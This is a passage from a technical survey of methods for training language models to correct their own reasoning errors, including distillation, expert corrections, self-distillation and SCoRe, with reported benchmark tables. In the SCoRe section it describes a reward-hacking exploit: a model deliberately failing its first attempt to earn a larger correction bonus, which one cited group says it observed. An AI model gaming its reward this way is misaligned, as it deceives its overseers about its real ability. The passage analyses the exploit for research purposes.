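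Suppose the student writes the wrong sum 9872 + 86380 = 106252, and treat each sum as one token. If the student gave it a probability of 0.6 and the expert gives it 0.01, the reward is log(0.01/0.6), or about −4.1, so the student becomes less likely to make this mistake. On the next line, the student adds 740400 to the wrong total and gets 846652. This addition is correct given the earlier error, so both models may give it a probability of 0.95, and the reward is zero. If the expert instead gave "Wait" a probability of 0.2 at this point and the student gave it 0.01, writing "Wait" would earn a reward of about +3, but the student would write it only about once in a hundred attempts.

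On-policy distillation is better suited to preventing mistakes than to teaching a model to correct them. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls the usual token-level form myopic because it treats each prefix separately and ignores what a token leads to later. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) adds that scoring the tokens after a wrong step cannot correct that step and may reinforce the path the student has taken. When a capable student was trained only on problems it had failed, its probabilities on the training answers moved closer to the expert's, but its accuracy on new problems fell.

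Comparing the models' probabilities for every possible token helps a little, because "Wait" then affects training even when the student doesn't write it. But reverse divergence weights each token by the student's probability, so a word the student hardly ever uses still has little effect on training. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this full comparison and a version that needs less compute because it uses only a subset of tokens.

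On-policy distillation can also be weak at correcting confident mistakes. Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* that the common form makes only small updates to tokens the student was sure of, even if the expert disagrees. Each update is scaled by one minus the probability the student gave the token. If the expert gives a token 0.01, the update against it is about 2.0 when the student gave it 0.5, but under 0.05 when the student gave it 0.99. Cao and colleagues propose matching the two models' probabilities for the token directly, which avoids this extra suppression.

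Despite these limits, the method usually beats training on the expert's own answers. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision*, training on expert solutions raised the 1.7B student's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 34.1% to 46.7%, and on-policy distillation raised it to 50.1%. A 0.6B student's average rose from 16.4% to 23.8% with expert solutions and to 34.8% with on-policy distillation. These scores measure only final answers, so much of the gain may come from making fewer mistakes rather than correcting them.

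On-policy distillation needs the expert's token probabilities for text the expert did not write, and most commercial services do not provide them. It also starts slowly if the student is weak, because the expert scores runs that have already failed. After about 3,000 training samples, Li and colleagues' 4B student solved 13% of a 100-task subset with on-policy distillation and 20% with either kind of expert takeover.

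### Making the expert's guidance more reliable

The flawed prefix trap is worse for on-policy distillation than for expert corrections, because no verifier removes the bad guidance. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision*, about a third of all training tokens followed prefixes from which the expert would reach the right answer less than 20% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues respond by giving more weight to wrong answers to which the expert assigns a high probability, relative to other answers to the same problem. For right answers, they don't use the expert and instead reinforce the student's own text, with more weight on answers to which the student assigned a low probability. Their 1.5B student averaged 55.2%, compared with 52.3% under ordinary on-policy distillation. Reversing the weights on wrong answers cut accuracy on a 2024 competition from 42.7% to 38.6%, which suggests that the weighting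 helps. However, their method trained on eight answers per problem and the baseline on one, so some of the improvement may come from extra data.

Other methods avoid the damaged text. In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the expert is a version of the student with extra information, and it guides the student on the whole of a right answer but only the early part of a wrong one. Stopping early keeps the more reliable guidance, but the student never trains on the late states where it most needs to recover.

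The expert can also be trained to continue well from the student's text. In *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026), a 4B expert outscored its student by 48.5 points when both started from the problem, but by only 9.9 points when the expert had to continue from the first 90% of the student's answers. After training on student prefixes, the expert led by 35.2 points at the same 90% cutoff. It also guided the student better, even though it had become less accurate when working alone.

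*Recovering Reliable Supervision* instead has the expert first list the errors in a failed answer, using the reference answer as a guide. The student then rewrites the answer from its last error onward, and the expert scores the rewrite, both with the list in view. The student trains on the rewrite without seeing the list. Three quarters of the way from where the rewriting starts to the end of the answer, the expert had a 67% chance of finishing correctly from the rewrite, compared with 14% from the original.

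The scores also separated corrections from continued errors much more clearly when the expert had the list. At 132 cut points, a short correction outscored a continuation of the mistake by 0.24 per token without the list and by 1.47 with it. The method raised the 1.7B student's average from 50.1% to 54.7%. RelayOPD, in which the expert takes over parts of the student's answer, reached 53.7%.

Two variants help separate the effect of the hint from the effect of who writes the correction. Both leave the reference answer out of the list, a change that gives 53.7% on its own. The result fell to 53.1% when the expert wrote the new text, and to 52.5% when the expert scored it without the list. According to the paper, chance variation between runs is about half a point, so who writes the correction may hardly matter, while the hint seems to help somewhat.

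The paper also ran a cut-and-continue test on problems from outside the training data. The student trained with the new method succeeded 2.3 percentage points more often than one trained by ordinary on-policy distillation when continuing from wrong prefixes written by the original student, and about 4 points more often when those prefixes were cut at the latest points. The two students did equally well from correct prefixes, so the gain, though small, appeared in the cases the method was meant to improve.

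### Repairing the student's worst drafts

*LLM4Cov* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies expert correction to testbenches, programs that exercise a chip design in simulation before manufacture. A simulator scores each draft by its coverage, or how much of the design it exercises, so there is no need to search for the first mistake. The student writes several drafts, the developer mostly picks the one with the lowest coverage, and the expert rewrites it using the simulator's report. The rewrite that raises coverage most becomes a training example if the increase is large enough.

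They trained a 4B student in three stages, each starting from the model that the previous stage produced. The expert wrote both the drafts and the repairs in the first stage. In the second, the student wrote the drafts and the expert repaired them. In the third, the student did both. The table gives the pass rate on 83 designs for the first draft and after three rounds of repair with simulator feedback:

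| Model | First draft | After three repairs | Gain from repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 13.7% | 28.4% | 14.7 |
| After expert drafts and repairs | 45.5% | 60.2% | 14.7 |
| After student drafts, expert repairs | 48.7% | 67.0% | 18.3 |
| After student drafts and repairs | 48.2% | 69.2% | 21.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the first stage, which used no on-policy data, but that stage did not change the gain from repairs. The two stages with on-policy drafts raised that gain while adding less than 4 points to the first-draft score. The final student also scored higher than its expert, which reached 63.9%. With only 83 designs, the smaller differences are uncertain. These results also do not measure intrinsic self-correction, because the student uses simulator feedback.

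In separate comparisons with equal simulator budgets, the student learned more from expert repairs of its own drafts than from expert repairs of expert drafts while it was still much weaker than the expert. Choosing the worst drafts worked better than choosing the best, the middle or a random selection. Training on the stages in order worked better than mixing all the data, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the examples staying matched to the current student.

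### What the corrections might cost

The following figures are invented. A developer has 2,000 problems, and each turn costs 1 unit with the student and 10 with the expert. Either model needs 30 turns to finish a problem from the start, and the expert needs 20 to finish one after taking over. The expert solves 70% of problems from the start and 60% after a takeover. A repetition filter removes 4% of the runs that pass.

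With a random switch, the student works for an average of 15 turns per problem and uses 30,000 units in total. It finishes a quarter of the problems before the switch, and the expert continues the other 1,500, using 200 units on each. Of these, 900 pass, and the filter keeps 864. If 60% of those contain a student mistake, the developer has 518 real corrections.

To switch to the expert after the student's first mistake, the developer lets the student finish every problem, which uses 60,000 units, and keeps the 1,200 runs that fail. Finding the first mistake uses 50 units per run, and the expert's continuation uses 200. This leaves 691 runs, all with a correction.

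| Method | Total cost | Usable runs | Runs with a student mistake | Cost per run with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert works from the start | 600,000 | 1,344 | 0 | – |
| Expert takes over at a random turn | 330,000 | 864 | 518 | 637 |
| Expert takes over after the first mistake | 360,000 | 691 | 691 | 521 |
| Expert writes one turn after the first mistake | 132,000 | 1,200, unverified | 1,200 | 110 |

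Single turns use by far the fewest resources, but nobody knows which of them would have led to a solution. Finding the first mistake would also lose its advantage if a fifth of the steps identified as mistakes were actually fine. The resources used per real correction would then rise from 521 to 651, slightly more than with a random switch.

The expert's recovery rate matters more. If it fell from 60% to 30%, each correction after a first mistake would take 1,042 units. The developer has already found the mistake, so telling the expert where it is would add almost nothing.

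## Having the model write corrections to its own flawed output

A developer training the strongest model available has no expert to supply corrections. The model can instead write the correction as well as the mistake. Both are then on-policy, which keeps the training text close to what the model would write anyway. This also saves the cost of an expert.

How close the training text is to the model's own writing may matter a good deal. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured how probable a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model found several kinds of training text for hard mathematics problems. The model's own working with one corrected step was the most probable, then its own complete rewrites, then answers by DeepSeek-R1, then reference solutions. Models fine-tuned on each kind of text ranked in much the same order on new problems. Yang and colleagues caution that this does not prove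 that the higher probability caused the better results, and the texts also differ in length and style.

A model may struggle to correct its own mistake, because if it could easily write the correction, it might not have made the mistake. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) similarly argues that when an agent critiques its own run, the policy that failed also writes the critique, so the critique is only as good as that policy's understanding of its environment.

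Yang and colleagues collected 334 problems that their model had failed 128 times in a row. When the model continued from its own working, cut just before the first wrong step, it solved 31 of them at least once. With the wrong step left in, it solved 29, and starting from scratch it solved 40. Removing the mistake made almost no difference, so the model seems unable to do the step correctly on these problems. They are an extreme case, however, because the researchers chose problems the model had repeatedly failed.

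To get usable corrections, a developer therefore has to give the model an advantage it will not have once deployed, such as many tries, a successful run to copy from, or a worked solution.

### Sampling until a correction passes

If a model corrects a certain mistake 5% of the time, 16 tries will produce at least one correction in 56% of cases. A verifier can then pick out the successes. Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina (2025), in *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models*, call their version of this method STaSC. It builds on STaR and works like this:

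1. Sample one or more first answers to each question.
2. Sample one or more second attempts for each first answer.
3. Keep the pairs in which a wrong first answer led to a right second one.
4. Fine-tune on the second attempts, leaving the first answers out of the loss.
5. Repeat with the new model.

They ran up to ten rounds with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini on 500 factual questions and tested on another 500. With one first answer and one second attempt per question, Qwen produced no successful corrections in the first round, so it had nothing to train on and needed more samples to get started.

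Moskvoretskii and colleagues also compared new mistakes with old ones. In one version, the latest model writes the first answers. In the other, the untrained model always writes them, and the trained model only corrects. The table gives the best accuracy in any round, with each round's training starting from the previous round's model:

| Model | Who writes the first answers | First accuracy | Second accuracy |
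|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | The untrained model | 29.4% | 37.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | The latest model | 39.2% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | The untrained model | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | The latest model | 23.6% | 23.0% |

Phi-3-mini's first answers improved by almost 10 points, although only second attempts counted toward the loss. By the end of training, second attempts scored barely higher than first ones. The model had mostly learned to give better first answers rather than to correct its mistakes.

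If the untrained model always writes the first answers, its mistakes never change, so a separate corrector can train on exactly the kind of mistakes it will have to correct in use. Phi-3-mini gained 8 points this way, but the corrector may just have been better at answering the questions, and the experiment did not compare its corrections with answers written from scratch. The reported scores also come from whichever round did best on the test questions, which inflates them.

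Adding pairs in which both answers were right made Phi-3-mini worse. When the latest model wrote the first answers, these pairs lowered Phi-3-mini's best second-answer accuracy from 39.4% to 35.6%. Kumar and colleagues had used such pairs to stop a model from changing right answers to wrong ones, but here they seem to have encouraged overfitting.

As with expert corrections, a verifier skews the data toward easy mistakes. Suppose a model makes 50 mistakes that it can correct 40% of the time and 50 that it can correct 2% of the time. With 8 tries at each, it produces about 160 corrections of the easy mistakes and 8 of the hard ones, so 95% of the data corrects easy mistakes. Keeping at most one correction per mistake lowers that share to 87%, and also raising the number of tries to 64 lowers it to 58%.

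Sampling more continuations also produces more that reach the right final answer through bad reasoning. If another 1% of continuations do this, they make up about 2% of the accepted corrections for easy mistakes and a third of those for hard ones. Unit tests or checks on individual steps would catch more of them than a check on the final answer.

### Splicing a failed run onto a successful one

An agent that has failed a task may have succeeded on another try that began the same way. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-R*, join the two runs to make a correction:

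1. Use Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many branching sequences of actions and concentrates on promising branches, to collect good and bad runs with a shared beginning.
2. Have the current model read a bad run and identify the first action it recognizes as wrong.
3. Cut the bad run just after that action.
4. Add one of ten handwritten remarks admitting the error.
5. Attach the rest of the good run, starting from the point where the two runs separated.
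6. Train on the remark and the good actions, with a loss mask over the bad ones.
7. Repeat with the new model, raising the score that a good run must reach.

The environment's final score shows which runs succeeded, so the model only has to find the error in a run already known to be bad. The simpler alternative keeps the whole bad run and adds the good one after it. An agent trained on such data would learn to reconsider only after finishing the task badly, when the damage may already be done. In Yuan and colleagues' method, the point where the bad run is cut off can move earlier as the model learns to recognize errors sooner.

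The splice creates a mismatch, because the good run's actions and observations come from a situation in which the bad actions never happened. This may hardly matter on a shopping site, where the agent can usually search again. In a simulated laboratory, though, a bad action might use up a substance that the attached run still needs. Cutting the bad run early limits the mismatch but cannot remove it. *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* instead has the agent retry from the turn that caused the failure, so its new actions follow from a situation it actually reached.

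The corrections are also only partly on-policy. The current model chose the good actions, but not in response to the mistake, and people wrote the remarks. A student could learn to produce a stock apology without learning when one is needed.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on online shopping, science experiments and a crafting game, using 200 tasks in each of two environments and 100 in the third. They mixed in complete good runs, because training on spliced runs alone might make it harder for the agent to find the right path in the first place. The first round used 3 to 9 spliced runs for every good one. They report that over three rounds the agents got better at recovering from errors and avoiding loops, and that the method outperformed the baselines by 5.59%. They also report that it worked better than training on expert runs.

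### Using the solution to rewrite one step

Mathematics datasets often include worked solutions. A model that cannot solve a problem may still be able to compare its failed attempt with such a solution and find where the two diverge. Yang and colleagues use this ability in a method they call intervention training:

1. Have the model attempt a hard problem, and keep a wrong answer.
2. Give the model its answer and the reference solution, and ask it to check every step.
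3. Have it write a replacement for the first wrong step.
4. Discard replacements that contain the final answer.
5. Have the model continue from each replacement 32 times without the solution, and discard those that never lead to a right answer.
6. Fine-tune on the working before the error and the new step.
7. Continue with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The training text stays so close to the model's own because the replacements are usually under 200 tokens long, in answers that average nearly 7,000.

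Of the 334 hard problems, the model solved 80 when it continued from a replacement step it had written after seeing the solution, compared with 29 when the wrong step stayed in. When it wrote the replacement without seeing the solution, it solved 47, only 7 more than when it started from scratch, so most of the benefit came from seeing the solution. A 30-billion-parameter model wrote better replacements, which raised the number solved to 101, so a stronger model still helps when one is available.

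Yang and colleagues also report a 22-fold rise in the success rate, from 0.0713% to 1.56%, but the lower figure is doubtful. With the stated 32 continuations per problem, that rate would mean about 8 successes, too few to account for the 29 problems solved. The counts of solved problems are a safer comparison.

The results depended heavily on which parts of the answer the model trained on. In a trial on 235 problems, a model fine-tuned on the early working and the new step solved 202 at least once. Leaving the early working out of the loss reduced this to 162. Without that training, the model may start its answer differently and never reach the situation the new step was meant for. Training on the early working, the new step and the rest of the successful answer reduced the number to 111. The researchers think copying whole answers narrows what the model will try during later reinforcement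 learning.

The gains of Yang and colleagues' method over reinforcement learning alone are smaller on new problems than in the overall averages. On 40 olympiad problems, the untrained model scored 11.7%, reinforcement learning alone reached 23.5%, and the final model reached 25.6%. The overall averages are 33.7 for their method and 28.3 for reinforcement learning alone, but these include the score on the training problems. On the four held-out tests, the averages are 34.9 and 32.0. Fine-tuning on reference solutions before reinforcement learning gives 21.2, below the untrained model's 25.1, and fine-tuning on the model's own complete rewrites gives 28.7. Two of the tests count a problem as solved if any of eight answers is right.

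The method has a more basic limit for self-correction, which is that the new step replaces the wrong one, so the training text contains no mistake. The model learns to avoid the error but gets no practice at noticing one it has already written. A developer could keep the wrong step, mask it, and have the model write a correction after it, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

### A copy of the model that has seen the solution

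On-policy self-distillation also relies on a worked solution but doesn't require a written correction. It works like on-policy distillation, except that the expert is a frozen copy of the student that is also given the solution. The student, which isn't given the solution, trains to match the copy's probabilities.

In the common form described in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, the loss at each position is

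loss = Σ P(v) log(P(v) / S(v))

where P(v) is the expert's probability for token v, S(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence. It weights each token by the expert's probability, so a word that the student hardly ever writes can still count. If the expert gives "Wait" a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.01, that word adds about 0.6 to the loss.

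In practice, the expert may seldom favor "Wait", because it already has the solution and so has less reason to hesitate. The paper cites Kaur and colleagues (2026), who found that experts with a solution penalized words that signal reconsideration. The usual method also caps each token's contribution at 0.05, and a contribution above the cap no longer pulls the student toward that token. But in a single run, removing the cap reduced a 4B model's average on five mathematics competitions from 60.4% to 45.2%.

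*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* audits this method on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers first tested whether the expert can use the solution at all. They cut off 50 of each model's answers just after a verified error and had the expert continue. The expert recovered in 48.5% to 66.0% of cases without the solution, depending on the model, and in 74.5% to 88.5% with it.

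Yet when asked whether a prefix was correct so far, the expert flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the flawed ones, even with the solution. Unlike the multiplication model, which often recognized mistakes it didn't correct, this expert often reached a right answer without recognizing the mistake. It may have been solving the problem again from the solution, in which case the student would learn little from its probabilities about where the error was. Consistent with this, the gap between the expert's and student's probabilities distinguished wrong answers from right ones little better than chance in most settings.

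In the audit, the largest lasting gains came when the expert ran with thinking on and the student with thinking off. These gains did not depend on showing the expert the solution. After 100 updates, students whose expert saw only the problem outscored those whose expert also saw the solution, by 15.2 points for the 4B model and 8.6 points for the 8B model. The students seem to have learned to do with thinking off some of what they already did with thinking on.

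When expert and student both had thinking on, models trained with ordinary self-distillation scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below the untrained models. Those trained with Purified OPSD, a variant that discounts the part of the expert's signal that comes only from the solution, scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above them. Solutions can therefore help, but ordinary self-distillation does not reliably transfer that benefit to the student.

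### Training directly on verified corrections

The audit's fourth question was whether a student that trains on good corrections will use them when it works alone. The researchers first built sets of corrections for the 4B and 8B models:

1. They took questions that the model had sometimes answered rightly and sometimes wrongly.
2. GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger outside model, marked an error in a wrong answer and wrote a repair instruction that did not reveal the final answer.
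3. The frozen Qwen3 model received the solution and the instruction, and wrote four continuations from just after the error.
4. The researchers kept continuations that finished and reached the right answer.
5. GPT-5.6-Sol removed those that were invalid or relied on the unseen solution.
6. The shortest remaining correction for each question became the training example.

For the 4B model, 383 of 499 continuations passed the last check, covering 125 questions. The researchers trained on 100 of these questions and held out 25. For the 8B model, they trained on 82 of 102 questions and held out 20.

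Each training run had 48 updates of 32 examples. Corrections replaced none, a quarter, half or all of the ordinary self-distillation updates, and the researchers ran every version with three random seeds. They masked the flawed prefix and trained on up to 1,024 tokens of each correction. With thinking on and no solution available, the models then continued from held-out errors and also solved the same questions from the start:

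| Model and share of correction updates | Loss on held-out corrections | Accuracy from the error | Accuracy from the question | Five competitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 0.414 | 91.5% | 88.0% | 60.4% |
| 4B, none | 0.441 | 93.8% | 89.5% | 60.2% |
| 4B, a quarter | 0.404 | 92.0% | 90.0% | 58.9% |
| 4B, half | 0.384 | 89.3% | 91.0% | 56.5% |
| 4B, all | 0.361 | 87.7% | 87.2% | 53.2% |
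| 8B, untrained | 0.418 | 86.3% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| 8B, none | 0.415 | 88.5% | 90.2% | 63.5% |
| 8B, a quarter | 0.404 | 87.9% | 89.6% | 62.5% |
| 8B, half | 0.397 | 87.1% | 89.6% | 62.6% |
| 8B, all | 0.385 | 86.9% | 90.6% | 60.1% |

More correction training made the held-out corrections more predictable to the model. For the 4B model, the loss on them fell from 0.414 to 0.361, so its typical probability for each token rose from about 66% to 70%. Accuracy when starting from an error did not improve correspondingly, and every version trained with corrections ended below ordinary self-distillation.

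Even with extra help, the 4B model trained only on corrections did worse than the untrained model. With the repair instruction in the prompt, it succeeded 91.2% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the untrained model. When the researchers supplied the first 32 tokens of a correction, it succeeded 85.8% of the time, compared with 91.0% for the untrained model, so failing to start a correction was not its only problem.

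Two controls help explain the loss of accuracy on the competitions. One is the 4B copy mentioned earlier, which trained on complete correct solutions instead of corrections. Its competition average stayed at 59.7%, so repeated training on a small dataset was not enough to cause the fall to 53.2%.

The same-prefix control kept the mistakes fixed and changed only how the model wrote the corrections. The untrained 4B model, without the solution or the instruction, recovered from 76 of the 100 training prefixes. The researchers trained one copy on these unaided recoveries and another on the aided corrections for the same 76 prefixes, matching the order and length of the examples:

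| Corrections used for training | Accuracy from the error | Five competitions | Answers cut off by the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written without help | 87.5% | 59.5% | 3.2% |
| Written with the solution and instruction | 85.2% | 53.2% | 0.2% |

The damage to competition performance thus came mainly from the aided corrections rather than the flawed prefixes. The copy trained on the aided corrections almost never ran out of space, so it may have learned to stop before checking enough. The unaided recoveries were much less harmful, but they did not help either, since the untrained model reached 91.5% when starting from the held-out errors.

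The researchers call this experiment a pilot, and its results on recovery are weak evidence. The untrained models already recovered from 86% to 92% of the held-out errors, which left little room for improvement. The gap between self-distillation and full correction training is 6.2 points for the 4B model, or about one and a half questions out of 25. For the 8B model, it is a third of a question out of 20. The three seeds measure variation in training, but not variation from the choice of held-out questions. The evidence for the drop in competition performance is stronger, because it comes from 153 problems with 12 answers to each.

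### Signs that the corrections are not working

Corrections may rely on information that the model will not have. For example, a correction might read "The total should be 42, so I must have missed a case" when nothing in the earlier working gives 42. It may reach the right answer and pass the verifier, but it does not show a student how to find the missing case. The risk seems greater on hard problems. When the audit's experts solved problems they had previously failed by using the solution, judges found only 45.7% of the improved answers self-contained, and a third closely reproduced the solution. On easier problems, 87.5% of recoveries were self-contained.

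Removing corrections that state the final answer catches only the most obvious cases. The pilot's corrections passed a stricter check and still did more harm than corrections the model wrote unaided. A developer can also measure the probability the model assigns to each correction when it hasn't been shown the solution. A very improbable token at the decisive step is worth checking, although it could equally be a useful idea that the model lacked.

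Many mistakes never receive a correction, which skews the training data toward easy errors. Yang and colleagues obtained usable steps for only 1,076 of about 4,000 hard problems, even with reference solutions. The pilot used only questions that the model could already answer some of the time. To measure the skew, researchers could group mistakes by how often the model recovers unaided and count the accepted corrections in each group.

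A falling loss does not reliably show that training has succeeded. In the pilot, ordinary self-distillation raised the 4B model's loss on the held-out corrections from 0.414 to 0.441, but its accuracy when continuing from the error rose by 2.3 points. Full correction training lowered the loss but reduced accuracy by 3.8 points. Running the cut-and-continue test at each checkpoint, on new mistakes by the current model, would reveal such mismatches between loss and accuracy before training ends.

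## Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts

Fine-tuning on corrections makes the accepted text more probable, but in the Qwen3 pilot this did not help the models recover from more errors. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers instead of particular text. With two attempts at each problem, a training step works like this:

1. The current model answers a batch of problems, usually several times each.
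2. It receives each answer back with an instruction to correct any error, and answers again.
3. A verifier scores every answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Training makes an attempt more probable if it scored above the average for that problem, and less probable if it scored below.
5. The updated model begins the next step with new answers.

The model writes new answers at every training step, so both the mistakes and the corrections stay on-policy. If the model stops making carry errors, they soon disappear from the training data. Nobody has to find the first wrong step or write a correction. Second attempts that turn a right answer into a wrong one count against the model.

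### How a model can earn the reward without correcting anything

Kumar and colleagues first tried a plain version of this method that rewarded only the second attempt. Accuracy rose on both attempts, because the same network produces both, but the gap between them did not grow. The model also changed its answer less and less often. Training on new samples from the model had addressed distribution shift but did not prevent behavior collapse.

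Rewarding right answers may not teach a model to correct its mistakes. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 problems right at first, then corrects 20 wrong answers and keeps all its right ones. Another gets 70 right at first and repeats every answer. Both end with 70 right answers, so they earn the same reward for the second attempt. If the first attempt also counts, the model that corrects nothing earns 140 points and the other earns 120.

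Kumar and colleagues argue that learning to correct mistakes would carry over better to new problems than learning good first answers to the training problems, which a model can do without learning to correct. But the training reward doesn't measure performance on new problems. Collapse also makes further collapse more likely, because a model that rarely changes its answers produces few successful corrections to reinforce.

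### SCoRe's two stages

Their 2024 remedy was SCoRe, short for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning. Let r₁ and r₂ be the scores of the two attempts. Let D₁ and D₂ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model's probabilities and the original model's on each attempt, which measures how far training has moved the model. For mathematics, each stage maximizes the average of:

Stage I: r₂ − 0.1 × D₁

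Stage II: r₁ + r₂ − 0.01 × (D₁ + D₂), plus a bonus

Stage I rewards only the second attempt and keeps the first close to the original model's. The penalty on D₁ is ten times the usual one, which also applies here but is small enough to omit from the formula. For code, the weight was 0.25. Because the model can't gain much by improving its first answers, it has to improve its second ones. By the end of the stage, the two attempts differ more often than they do under plain reinforcement learning.

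Stage II then trains both attempts. The second attempt earns a bonus of α × (r₂ − r₁), with α set to 10:

| First attempt | Second attempt | First attempt's reward | Bonus | Second attempt's reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | +10 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus gives fixing a wrong answer no more weight than preserving a right one, although Kumar and colleagues describe it as a reward for progress. The first score, r₁, is already fixed when the model writes its second attempt. After a wrong first attempt, a right second attempt earns 11 and a wrong one earns 0. After a right first attempt, the rewards are 1 and −10. A right second attempt is therefore worth 11 points more than a wrong one in both cases, compared with 1 point more without the bonus. Averaged over many samples, the bonus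 has the same effect as counting the second score eleven times.

The first attempt gets no share of the bonus, which removes an incentive to fail it on purpose. If both attempts shared the total, a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 11 points, while two right answers would earn only 2. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) report in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* that they have seen this exploit in their own training code.

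Kumar and colleagues tried crediting the first attempt with 80% of the second attempt's reward and reducing α to 1, but the model still collapsed. Under those settings, a first attempt still earns more when both answers are right (1.8) than when the model gets the first wrong and fixes it (1.6).

In some experiments, they had the model revise both its own new first attempts and ones recorded from the original model. They found that this could help substantially, especially in Stage II and with limited training data, but they give no figures. The mistakes in the recorded attempts were off-policy, while the corrections were still on-policy.

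### What SCoRe improved

Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on 12,000 MATH problems and Gemini 1.0 Pro on the short Python tasks of MBPP. They tested the first on 500 other MATH problems and the second on HumanEval. Self-Refine, an earlier method that uses only prompts, served as one comparison:

| Test and method | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Net gain | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
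| MATH, untrained | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| MATH, Self-Refine | 52.8% | 51.8% | −1.0 | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval, untrained | 53.7% | 56.7% | +3.0 | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| HumanEval, Self-Refine | 53.7% | 52.5% | −1.2 | 9.8% | 11.0% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | +12.2 | 15.2% | 3.0% |

On MATH, the net gain from self-correction rose by 15.6 points, from −11.2 to 4.4. Of this, 14.4 points (72 problems) came from the trained model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 points (6 problems) came from it fixing more wrong answers.

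The reward gives equal weight to fixing a wrong answer and breaking a correct one, but the untrained model breaks answers far more often than it fixes them. At its test rates, a batch of 512 pairs would contain about 81 broken answers and 24 fixed ones. Learning to leave an answer alone is probably also easier than learning to find a mistake in it.

Much of the 15.6 points reflects how badly the untrained model responded to the instruction for the second attempt. With Self-Refine's prompts, the same untrained model lost only 1 point. SCoRe still did better, but comparing it with the plain instruction overstates its contribution.

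The 1.2-point gain may understate how much the model improved at fixing mistakes, because SCoRe left fewer mistakes to fix and those may have been harder. The untrained model fixed 23 of its 237 wrong answers (about 10%), and the trained model fixed 29 of its 200 (14.5%). But this difference of about 5 points has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the MATH results alone can't establish that the model got better at fixing its own errors.

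HumanEval is better evidence. On its 164 programming problems, the trained model fixed 25 wrong answers and broke 5 correct ones, while the untrained model fixed 13 and broke 8. The trained model's net gain was therefore 15 problems larger, and 12 of those came from fixing more wrong answers. It fixed 32% of its wrong first attempts, compared with 17% for the untrained model. This 15-point difference is slightly larger than the margin of error of about 13 points.

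Even there, the model may not have learned to find mistakes. Training usually improves first attempts, but this model's first attempts did not improve, and Stage I had penalized changes to them. The model may have learned to write better programs in general but written them only on the second attempt. Comparing its second attempts with the first attempts of a model trained on single answers would help test this, but Kumar and colleagues report no such model for code.

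Some corrections do look like real repairs. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, the model has to multiply two vectors and add the results. It first does this in one line and gets −13 for the last entry. On its second attempt, it keeps the same approach but writes out the two products before adding them, and gets the correct −7.

### Which parts of SCoRe matter

Kumar and colleagues also trained versions of the mathematics model with one part removed or replaced:

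| Training | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on one attempt | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
| No newly sampled first attempts | 60.4% | 60.6% | +0.2 |

If all these versions changed about as many answers as full SCoRe did, the difference between two net gains has a margin of error of roughly 3 points. So there is good evidence that training on two attempts matters and that the first attempts need to be new. It is less certain how much Stage I, the bonus and the choice of reinforcement learning over STaR each contribute.

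For a developer who only wants accurate answers, the best baseline for SCoRe is ordinary reinforcement learning, which reached 61.8% in a single attempt. SCoRe's second attempt scored 2.6 points higher, but the model had to write two answers.

The gap between attempts can easily close again, as it did in a further experiment with Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters. The experiment extended SCoRe to three attempts by splitting Stage I into two parts. After both parts, the model's accuracy on MATH was 16.6% on the first attempt and 23.2% on the third, a gain of 6.6 points. After Stage II, it was 23.0% on the first attempt and 24.0% on the third. Stage II improved accuracy mostly on the first attempt, so the model became more accurate overall but corrected itself much less.

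### Later versions with two or more attempts

The code for SCoRe is not public, so other groups have written their own versions. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, compared theirs with simpler training on two small open models. They tested on 500 MATH problems and averaged 32 answers to each, which reduces the noise:

| Training | Llama3-8B, first | Llama3-8B, final | Qwen2.5-1.5B, first | Qwen2.5-1.5B, final |
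|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 26.6% | 53.2% | 52.4% |
| One attempt | 32.4% | 32.4% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| Two attempts, without SCoRe's stages | 33.3% | 35.4% | 62.1% | 64.0% |
| SCoRe | 32.0% | 35.2% | 61.9% | 63.9% |
| PAG | 35.1% | 36.7% | 62.2% | 65.2% |

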